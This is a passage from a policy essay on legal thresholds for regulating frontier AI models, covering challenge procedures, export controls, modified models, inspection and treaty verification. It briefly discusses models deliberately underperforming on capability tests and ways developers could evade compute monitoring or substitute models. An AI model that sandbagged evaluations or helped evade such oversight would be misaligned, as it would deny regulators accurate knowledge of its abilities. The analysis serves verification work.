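- **It has more to prove.** A company under the DMA can get an investigation by calling the presumption into question. Article 52 asks the developer to demonstrate that its model poses no systemic risk.

Article 52 contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly", a difference that favours developers because a court could reasonably set a somewhat lower standard. Biondi also called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in this context "unfortunate", which weakens the argument that this word alone requires strong proof.

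Court challenges are slow even when they are expedited. The General Court took eight months under an expedited procedure and refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, so ByteDance had to comply while the case continued. More than three years after the designation, the appeal had only reached the stage of Biondi's opinion. Such a delay is a bigger problem for AI models than for social networks, because a leading model will usually have been replaced several times by then.

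### The export controls of June 2026

The US government took one day to restrict two Anthropic models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

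According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The government then withdrew the controls, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

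The government published no test, score or threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reported concern was that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Without a published standard, outsiders could not judge who was right.

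The letter cited two legal powers, one over emerging technologies and the other over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not disclose the order or its basis when it acted. Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, but never one this broad. The department's published advice had long treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, so Anthropic had little chance of foreseeing the restriction. When the controls ended, it was unclear why officials had changed their minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

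Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate, and it had both models back in less than three weeks. That was much quicker than a lawsuit would have been, but it produced no ruling that another developer could rely on. A customer with employees in Canada did sue, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Such suits are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. Kessler said that a letter of this kind did not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application would involve.

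The episode makes the voluntary framework in the June executive order look much less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered. A developer may therefore face consequences for crossing an unpublished threshold.

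### What a fair challenge procedure needs

A capability trigger needs a way to challenge results that is faster than the EU courts and more open than a private letter. The deadlines below are illustrative, but meeting them would settle most disputes while the model was still in use.

| Step | Days after the provisional result |
|---|---|
| The regulator gives the developer its reasons and the test transcripts | 5 |
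| The developer files its challenge | 20 |
| The regulator retests the model on new questions | 40 |
| A neutral expert reports to both sides | 50 |
| The regulator issues a final decision with written reasons | 60 |

Transcripts record the questions, the model's answers and every tool it used. They would let a developer find mistakes such as the setup error in the UK AI Security Institute's December hacking test. Because transcripts also reveal secret questions, the regulator could show them to a few named people under a confidentiality order, or release them and retire the questions. The law should explicitly give developers the right to see them. In February 2026 the General Court refused one of ByteDance's lawyers access to Commission documents about the company's designation because the documents were connected to court proceedings, according to *ByteDance's lawyer sees request for DMA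 documents rejected by EU judges* (Comte, 2026).

Access to transcripts need not lead to an argument over every question. Suppose the line is 60% on a 200-question test, and a model gets 126 (63%) right. If the developer shows that some of the correctly answered questions were faulty, the regulator can remove them and recalculate. The developer would have to discredit 16 of them to bring the model below the line (110 correct out of 184). If it can identify only five doubtful questions, the challenge fails even if all five are faulty, so nobody has to debate them.

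A retest should use the same saved version of the model, or the developer could submit a weakened one. The regulator should then combine the two results. If the second result replaced the first, developers slightly above the threshold would appeal in the hope of better luck.

**The neutral expert** should come from a list that neither side controls, and should be able to see the live questions and any classified material. This matters most for dangerous-capability tests, where the two sides may dispute whether a successful attack should count. A judge can easily check whether the regulator followed its own procedure, but would need help to decide whether a model broke into a network through skill or because of a mistake in the test set-up.

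**Duties during the challenge** can follow the same pattern as duties before a test. Protecting the model's weights and reporting serious incidents should start at once. Full audits and fines for failing to file reports can wait, as can adding the model to the public list of regulated models that the Commission must keep under Article 52.

Withdrawing a model from the market is much more damaging, and a law should allow it during a challenge only in an emergency. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process. The law could limit this power by making each emergency order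 expire after 14 days unless the government gives the developer its evidence and persuades a judge to extend the order.

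## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

A model that tests below a legal threshold may exceed it after being modified. Anyone who can change its weights or connect it to new tools can produce a more capable version, often cheaply. The developer of a closed model controls most such changes. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, may have thousands of modified versions, many made by people unknown to regulators.

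### Five ways to change a model

| Change | What the modifier does | New compute | How far behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, adjusting some or all of its weights | Usually a small fraction of the original | A lot on narrow tasks, usually less on general ability |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them | Almost none | Unpredictable, but can bring together skills from separate models |
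| Distillation | Trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" | The student's training, plus the teacher's work in producing examples | A lot, since the student can approach the teacher |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | Almost none | Usually a little worse, but cheaper to run |
| Added tools | Connects the model to software such as a search engine or a command line | None in training, more with each use | A lot on practical tasks, with the same weights |

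The European Commission suggests estimating training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. By this formula, a developer that trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^24 operations. A firm that fine-tunes the model on another billion tokens uses 6 × 10^20, one ten-thousandth as much. Eight A100 chips running at half their top speed could perform that many operations in about six days.

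*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates what such changes can achieve. In three model families, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute and could have a large effect on narrow tasks such as mathematics. General performance showed a statistically significant rise of about 2% only once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. Distillation and similar ways of reusing a model could cut the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual to answer questions could replace about 100 times more training. These figures are rough because the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings.

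The 2% figure now looks like a poor guide to what later training can do, because reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities much further. But reinforcement learning may take much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

A compute trigger misses many of these gains because they require so few operations. A capability trigger would cover any modified version that scored above the threshold, but only if someone tested it, and in principle every change could require a new test.

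### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU AI Act recognises that people can modify a model into a new one, but it does not specify when they take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, everything the original developer does after the start of pre-training counts as work on the same model. An outsider who modifies the model becomes the "provider", the Act's term for the responsible company, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

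For ordinary fine-tuning, the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that is about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10^24 operations. The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach this level and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

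If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. For the example model, this would lower the limit by a factor of 60, from 2 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22. Developers could spare modifiers this lower limit by publishing their training compute.

The modifier's duties depend on the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document its own changes and the data it used. If it was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would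 affect the risk.

That reasoning ties foreseeability to compute, but the two are only loosely related. A developer can easily foresee someone training its model on a trillion more tokens of ordinary text, but it may not foresee a small firm fine-tuning the model on private virology data, which takes far less compute and could be much more dangerous.

The rule also has gaps. If modifiers measure their work against the version they received, three firms in turn could each add 30% more compute, more than doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. Under the guidelines, a merged model's training compute includes that of all the models combined in it, so merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations produces one of 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But merging involves almost no training, so it is unclear whether the person who does it is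 a provider.

California's SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, the version was only a "derivative" of the original. The compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27.

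The one-third rule appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives April and July 2026 as dates for guidelines on this subject, but its description matches the text of 18 July 2025, so the dates are probably mistakes. The changes it lists from the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act mostly concern high-risk systems and AI-generated content, not modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a more recent set of answers from the AI Office links a modifier's duties to how much it changed the model and how much operational control it has.

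The fallback limits could still change, because one of them is a third of the 10^25 threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of that threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, in April, the Commission had not committed to changing it.

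### Deciding by how much behaviour changed

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) study what could replace or supplement compute here. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, their paper in the Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection, proposes comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models and describes two ways to do this.

The first compares **capability profiles**. An evaluator uses the ADeLe method to measure each model's ability in four broad cognitive domains, then adds up the absolute differences. If the original has levels of (3.1, 2.8, 3.4, 3.0) and the modified model has (3.1, 2.9, 3.9, 2.8), the distance is 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other measures because successive changes in the same direction add up. A regulator could therefore catch a series of small modifications by comparing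 the latest version with the first.

The second compares **answers to individual questions**. Two models can have the same score but get different questions wrong. A measure called CAPA takes the models' observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy, and divides by the most that the difference could be:

**CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

Suppose two models each get 80% right on a test with four options per question and choose the same option 90% of the time. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and share a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. Independent models would score 0, and identical models that are fully certain of their answers would score 1. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not only their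 final choices.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. They set no cut-off for either measure because they see this as a policy choice that would require data on how many models each cut-off would affect.

The measure Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer is suited to deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, but much less suited to a capability trigger. Fine-tuning a model to excel at one dangerous task might hardly change its results in four broad domains, and they accept that profiles would not pick up improvement on a few specific tasks. Comparing answers on a set of biology or hacking questions would be more sensitive. The sum also treats losses and gains alike, so removing a model's knowledge of weapons could make it "new" in the same way as adding some. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave aside whether a change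 moves a model into or out of the systemic-risk class.

Measuring the distance is also expensive because someone has to test the modified model thoroughly, and by then the regulator could simply check whether the model is above the threshold.

Proxies that predict the change in behaviour would be more useful. The study proposes experiments to find them but does not report any. Researchers would apply one method, such as quantisation, at several strengths to several models, measure how much each model's profile changed, and check whether the method's strength predicted the size of that change. If so, a regulator could set a limit on the method itself. A single compute limit for all methods would not work well, because some kinds of fine-tuning achieve the same change with much less compute.

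It also treats tools and better prompting as changes to the system around a model, not to the model itself. This is reasonable for deciding who made a model, but a trigger based on what a model can do would then miss some of the easiest gains, unless the original test already included good tools.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models as well as models above its compute threshold, for which it also set a minimum compute cost of $100 million. The amendments of March 2026 removed the distillation provision and the cost minimum "in favor of California's language", according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center gives no other reason, so the change seems to have been made more to match California's law than because of any finding that distilled models are safe. New York now covers a distilled model only if it meets the general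 definition, which is based on 10^26 operations.

The EU counts only part of the compute used in distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate non-public training data with it, even for examples the developer discarded. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens to train a student with 10 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 in total, and training the student takes 6 × 10^22. The total is only about a tenth of the EU's threshold, however capable the student is.

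Like a performance-equivalence clause, New York's distillation clause was a way to cover capable models trained without much compute, and it would have caught some that both compute thresholds miss. But it could also have covered weak models, since distillation doesn't always produce a strong student, and it would have missed students of efficient teachers trained with less than 10^26 operations. Under a law based on capability tests, distillation would matter only as a reason to test a model.

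### An open model that a small firm pushes over the line

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has the same benchmark scores as Mistral Large in the Joint Research Centre's other study. Its index is 0.942, just below the line of 0.993 set by GPT-4o, and its developer releases the weights. A firm with five employees fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of mathematics. The model's score on the hardest mathematics problems rises from 55.6% to 65%, and its other scores stay the same. The index rises by 2.30 × 0.094, or 0.22, to 1.16.

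Under the Commission's guidelines, probably nobody would have to report this. The firm used one ten-thousandth of the original compute, far less than one-third. The original developer's model has not changed and is still below the reporting threshold. A regulator could argue that the actual test is whether the firm significantly changed the model's capabilities, which it did, and that one-third is only indicative. But the Commission's FAQ presents one-third as the rule, and a small firm could fairly rely on that.

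**Who must test?** Only the firm certainly has the new model, and it can run four question-and-answer tests but probably not a serious hacking or biology evaluation. The answer might be different if the firm had fine-tuned the model through the original developer's interface, because the guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

It makes more sense to divide the duties between the original developer and the firm that builds on its model, according to what each can do, than to give them all to one company. The firm can delay its release, document its data and report incidents, but it cannot describe how the developer trained the original model. Neither company can protect weights that are already public.

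In this case, the original developer should have foreseen the outcome. The model was 0.05 below the threshold, less than half the measurement error, and people often fine-tune open models on mathematics. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) similarly argues that operators of AI systems must anticipate which modifications will trigger new obligations. A developer whose model had started at 0.3 would be much harder to blame.

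### Three ways to allocate the duties

A law could require **a new test after any listed change**, such as fine-tuning above a certain size, merging, or distillation from a covered model. This works well for developers and established companies, which keep records and can plan for the cost, but badly for everyone else. If people released 5,000 modified versions in a year, and each took four tests at up to $1,000 apiece, testing could cost up to $20 million, mostly for models far below the capability threshold. Many hobbyists would ignore the rule, and a regulator would struggle to find them. A size cutoff would also miss fine-tuning on small amounts of dangerous data.

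Another option is to **test the original with a margin for later improvement**. Before releasing the weights, the developer or an evaluator would fine-tune the model as users are likely to, add good tools, and count the best result. Alternatively, the regulator could lower the threshold for open models by a fixed amount. A margin of 0.22, the gain in the example, would lower it to about 0.77. This option gives the work to the company best able to do it, while the company can still decide not to release the weights.

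The margin would also cover weaker models, and nobody knows how large it should be. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how far fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will be developed soon. A margin that is generous in 2026 may be too small for the fine-tuning methods of 2028.

A third rule would place duties **only on people who knew, or should have known**, that their version crossed the line. This protects a student who uploads a harmless experiment, but it also rewards modifiers for not testing, since those who never run a test can truthfully say they did not know. The law could partly fix this by defining "should have known" by facts that are easy to check, such as publishing a score above the line, training on material about weapons or hacking, or receiving a warning from the regulator.

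The best arrangement probably applies each rule to a different group. A developer that releases weights would test with a margin, because it cannot take them back. Companies that sell modified models would retest after listed changes, but only if the original was already near the line. Individuals would have duties only when they knew or should have known, with a short period to respond after a warning. In the example, the original developer would have been covered from the start, and the five-person firm would have received the developer's test results and a clear instruction to check its own version before selling it.

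## What an outside inspector can check

A developer knows what models it has, including unreleased ones, how it trained them and what they can do. A regulator, or a government checking whether another country is complying with a treaty, may have to establish these facts without relying on the developer's account.

### The traces that training leaves

Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, usually for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of each method for checking this chip and electricity use.

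| Trace | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and site inspections | How many AI chips a declared site has | What the chips computed, and whether other sites exist | Inspections are possible now, registers soon |
| Power use and heat | That a large computing site exists and is busy | Whether it is training AI or, say, modelling the climate | Possible now, roughly |
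| Cloud billing records | Who rented which chips and for how long | Chips the developer owns, and runs split between providers | Possible now |
| Training logs with saved weights | That a stated training run produced a stated model | Runs the developer never logged | Needs research |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | What the operations were for | Needs research |

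Power use is a weak sign of AI training for all but the largest runs. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Its training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. Software that combines power data with network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise it.

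An inspector could verify the most about a particular model from its training logs. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that it leads to the next copy. If 50 of a log's 1,000 intervals are false, repeating 60 random intervals would expose at least one false one about 96% of the time. But for a run of 10^26 operations, repeating 60 intervals would take 6 × 10^24 operations on computers that both sides trust. The log would also omit work outside the run, such as a teacher model generating training data.

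Ansari examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's voluntary arrangements. All three depended on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to check them. Heim and Koessler were right that a cloud provider could confirm a customer's figure, but someone has to require the provider to do so, and many leading developers also own chips, whose use an outside provider could not confirm.

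*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into checking the uses of compute that a developer declares and making sure there are no others. The second task is harder because the inspector has to account for every large group of chips.

Even a careful audit could miss several large training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. A company with 100,000 A100 chips could perform about 10^27 operations a year at full speed. An error of 6% would be 6 × 10^25 operations, enough for six secret training runs at the EU's threshold.

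### Finding, identifying and testing a model

To verify a capability, an inspector must learn that the model exists, confirm that the tested model is the one in use, get enough access to test it properly, and repeat the result. How hard this is depends mostly on who holds the model's weights.

| Step | Released weights | Access through an interface | Unreleased internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that it exists | Easy | Easy | Depends on the developer, its staff or intelligence |
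| Confirming its identity | Easy for an exact copy | Only by comparing behaviour | Needs inspectors on site or secure hardware |
| Getting enough access | Complete, given enough chips | Limited by safeguards and the provider's rules | Whatever the developer or the law allows |
| Repeating the result | Anyone can, indefinitely | Only until the provider changes the model | Only with continued access to a saved copy |

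**Released weights** are the easiest to check. An inspector can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the hash of the model that an earlier evaluator tested. A match confirms that the weights are the same. A different hash shows that someone changed the file but not whether the change matters, which is a problem when a model has thousands of modified versions.

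**An interface** lets the inspector send questions and receive answers, but the provider decides which model responds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none of their interfaces offered hardware-backed proof of which model had produced an answer. A provider could in principle prove this mathematically without revealing the model's weights, but for a leading model the proof would take far too much computing to be practical.

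An inspector can repeat the earlier tests and look for a change in the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests this for models already on sale. Repeating the tests would expose a crude substitution but probably not a subtle one, since two runs of GPQA-diamond on the same model can differ by almost 7 percentage points through chance alone. Results can also change when the developer is honest, because companies often keep changing a model after outside evaluators have tested it.

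**An unreleased model** is the hardest to check because the inspector may not know to ask for it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs and proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Those figures would help show how fast a company is developing AI, but they would not prove that it had declared every model.

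Intelligence agencies can sometimes infer a model's strength from its effects, such as a sudden rise in what a company or an army can do. Scher and Thiergart point out that two important uses, AI development and hacking, might produce no such signs. A company or government can easily keep both internal. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, so they could start soonest. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

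Once the inspector finds an internal model, secure hardware could confirm its identity. The weights and test software would run in a sealed part of the chip, which would issue a signed hash. The inspector would check for the same hash when the company later used the model. As of April 2026, according to Ansari's hardware study, this worked on single chips but not on the large groups of chips that leading models need. Until it works on those groups, inspectors would have to watch the tests on site, which would give them more chances to see secrets.

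### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If an inspector keeps the questions secret and a model answers them correctly, the model has the ability they test. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator tested it badly, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

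Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. The test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is present, and wrongly reports it 2% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the probability to 97%, but a negative result lowers it only to 23%, which is still high for a dangerous ability. Repeating the same test would help less than it seems, because whatever hid the ability the first time would probably hide it again.

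It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a capability trigger covers a model than to confirm that the model is exempt. An exemption should therefore be provisional, and the developer has to supply more evidence for a low score than for a high one.

The asymmetry described above concerns the step from a test score to an ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who thinks a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This seems to be the reverse of that asymmetry, but Righetti's argument concerns the later step from the tested ability to real harm, and it assumes that the tester got the model's best performance.

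Righetti's point limits what a high score proves. A high score is enough to show that the law applies if the threshold is a score on a named test, but not if the threshold is an effect such as "meaningful help" with a weapon.

Compute evidence has a similar asymmetry. A genuine log of a very large run proves that the run took place, but the lack of a log proves little. A compute limit is still easier to verify in principle, because an inspector can at least try to account for every chip and every hour, while nobody can list every prompt, tool and training method that might bring out a hidden ability.

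### Compute limits and evaluations in treaties

Most proposals for international agreements start with a limit on compute. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found limits far below those in national laws. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. PauseAI would also cover models that their developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, though it accepts that this would be hard to enforce.

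The lowest limit, 10^21 operations, would be extremely difficult to police. A single A100 running at full speed would pass it in a little more than five weeks, so inspectors would have to watch almost every AI chip in the world. Reaching 10^24 operations in ten weeks would take about 530 of these chips. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, so they suit limits of around 10^25 or higher.

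Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional" treaty that uses compute and evaluations in turn:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, which they revise and may combine with other measures.
2. Public evaluators test every model above it during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the country concerned must make sure that development pauses.

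Accredited private auditors could check the developers' security and management. The treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

The second and third steps require convincing the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and evidence for this is the hardest kind to get. The review also acknowledges that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Under its proposal, the institutes could ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. This moves the burden of proof to the developer, which knows the most about the model, but does not make the absence of unacceptable risk easier to prove.

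**Joint testing** between governments has begun on a small scale. The UK and US institutes together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Scholefield and colleagues take this as evidence that public bodies can audit models and share what they find, but they give no figure for how closely the two institutes' results agreed. A treaty would need that figure because each institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country and would have to accept the others' results for the rest. Two institutes could measure their agreement by separately running the same tests on the same saved model and publishing both sets of scores. Even then, close agreement between allies would be weak evidence that rivals would believe each other's results.

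### Why states may refuse to share

Inspections that reassure one country can expose another's secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would have had to admit inspectors, who might also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

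Testing an AI model puts secrets at risk on both sides. A state that hands over its model risks losing the weights. The inspecting state risks revealing its test questions, and a good set of questions about weapons or hacking shows what that state's experts know and which attacks worry them.

Technology could reduce the exposure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes monitoring hardware in data centres together with a shared data centre that both sides have checked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could show a model had stayed below an agreed capability level without revealing its exact score. This would suit a treaty well if both sides trusted the chips. A country that imports its chips from a rival has good reason to distrust them, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around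 most hardware checks until much more research is done.

A low score on a sealed test is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. If both governments must approve all the code beforehand, the evaluator has much less freedom to fine-tune the model or change its tools after a failure. A treaty that caps capability relies on low scores, so it would be harder to verify than one that requires each side to report its strongest models, although an inspector would still have to look for unreported ones.

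American and Chinese officials may soon have to discuss these trade-offs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the AI safety talks that came out of the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit as vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by authors from both countries, recommends that the two countries turn broad goals into specific claims each side can check and develop verification methods both trust.

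### Whether compute evidence is losing its value

The case for verifying compute has weakened since researchers first made it. In 2024 Belfield proposed that only countries with an approved system of AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips. He said that both efficiency gains, which have since arrived, and training spread across many sites would weaken the case for such plans.

After Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute. One such plan would let researchers publish better training methods because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if a small cluster is enough.

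Compute would remain visible after the disclosure, however, because even a run of 10^25 operations would occupy thousands of A100 chips for weeks. A treaty could lower its limit to keep up with efficiency gains, but this would require monitoring many more sites and harmless projects. Each reduction would also bring the limit closer to the point where inspection becomes impractical.

Spreading out the training causes a different problem. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers in several continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. A developer could also divide a run the size of BLOOM's into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations, each with a different cloud provider or account, but the run would still use the same chips for roughly as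 long. Spreading out a run therefore weakens evidence from power use and satellite images more than evidence from a complete chip register. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

Better methods may arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that counters and similar controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the controls.

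Evidence from capability tests does not weaken when models are trained on fewer chips, because those models are just as easy to test once an inspector has them. But inspectors would often rely on chips, power and cloud records to discover an undeclared model. Training on fewer chips leaves less of this evidence, so secret models become harder to find, and capability tests cannot help inspectors find them.

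## Combining compute and capability tests

Compute records help a regulator find a model, and a test shows what the model can do. A law that uses both has to specify how they fit together. There are five main ways to do it:

- **Either condition (OR).** The law covers a model that is above the compute line or above the capability line. California's SB 1047 worked like this until June 2024, when it still had its performance-equivalence clause.
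- **Both conditions (AND).** The law covers only models above both lines.
- **A sequence.** The regulator looks at compute first and tests only the models above the compute line. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to have outsiders test every model above a compute threshold starts this way.
- **A presumption.** The law treats a model above the compute line as capable until its developer shows that it isn't. The EU AI Act does this.
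- **Tiers.** Each condition that a model or its developer meets adds more duties.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, developers release 2,000 models, and a law ought to cover 200 of them. A compute threshold catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,800. A capability test catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%. We assume the errors are independent, meaning that the test is no more likely to miss a model the threshold missed than one it caught.

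An OR rule covers a model if either measure flags it. It misses a model that should be covered only if both measures miss it, which happens 20% × 10% = 2% of the time, so it catches 98% of these models. It exempts a model that should be exempt only if neither measure flags it, which happens 95% × 90% = 85.5% of the time, so it wrongly covers the other 14.5%. An AND rule covers a model only if both measures flag it. It catches 80% × 90% = 72% of the models that should be covered and wrongly covers 5% × 10% = 0.5% of those that should be exempt.

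| Rule | Caught, of 200 | Wrongly covered, of 1,800 | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 160 | 90 | 0 |
| Test alone | 180 | 180 | 2,000 |
| OR | 196 | 261 | 1,750 |
| AND, testing every model | 144 | 9 | 2,000 |
| Sequence | 144 | 9 | 250 |

The sequence gives the same results as AND because a model below the compute line is exempt whatever it scores, so testing it would waste money. The regulator tests only the 160 + 90 = 250 models above the line, an eighth of the total. OR is expensive because compute alone settles the status of only those 250 models, which are regulated whatever they score, and the regulator has to test the other 1,750.

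Following the compute line with a test also changes where the line should be. If compute is the only condition, a low line permanently covers many harmless models, but a later test would remove most of them. Suppose a lower line catches 95% of the models that the law should cover and wrongly flags 25% of the others. That leaves 640 models to test, and after the same test, the law covers 171 of the 200 models it should and 45 that it shouldn't. The lower line therefore catches 27 more models than the higher one but requires 390 more tests, which is probably worthwhile if the test is a cheap set of benchmarks.

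A presumption usually gives results between those of compute alone and those of the AND rule. If every developer with a low test score could get its model exempted, the results would match the AND rule. If the standard of proof were so strict that only half of them succeeded, the law would cover 152 of the 200 dangerous models and wrongly cover about 50 others. A well-designed standard would do better, because it would mostly keep dangerous models from being exempted.

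### Why the errors are unlikely to be independent

Both measures would misclassify some models. A small model with one dangerous skill uses little compute and gets a modest score on a general index, so it falls below both thresholds. A large but mediocre model that has memorised the benchmark questions could exceed both.

In other cases, compute thresholds and capability tests miss different models. A compute threshold misses capable models that were trained efficiently, which a good test catches. A developer can get a very large model past a capability test by testing it half-heartedly, but the model will still exceed the compute threshold.

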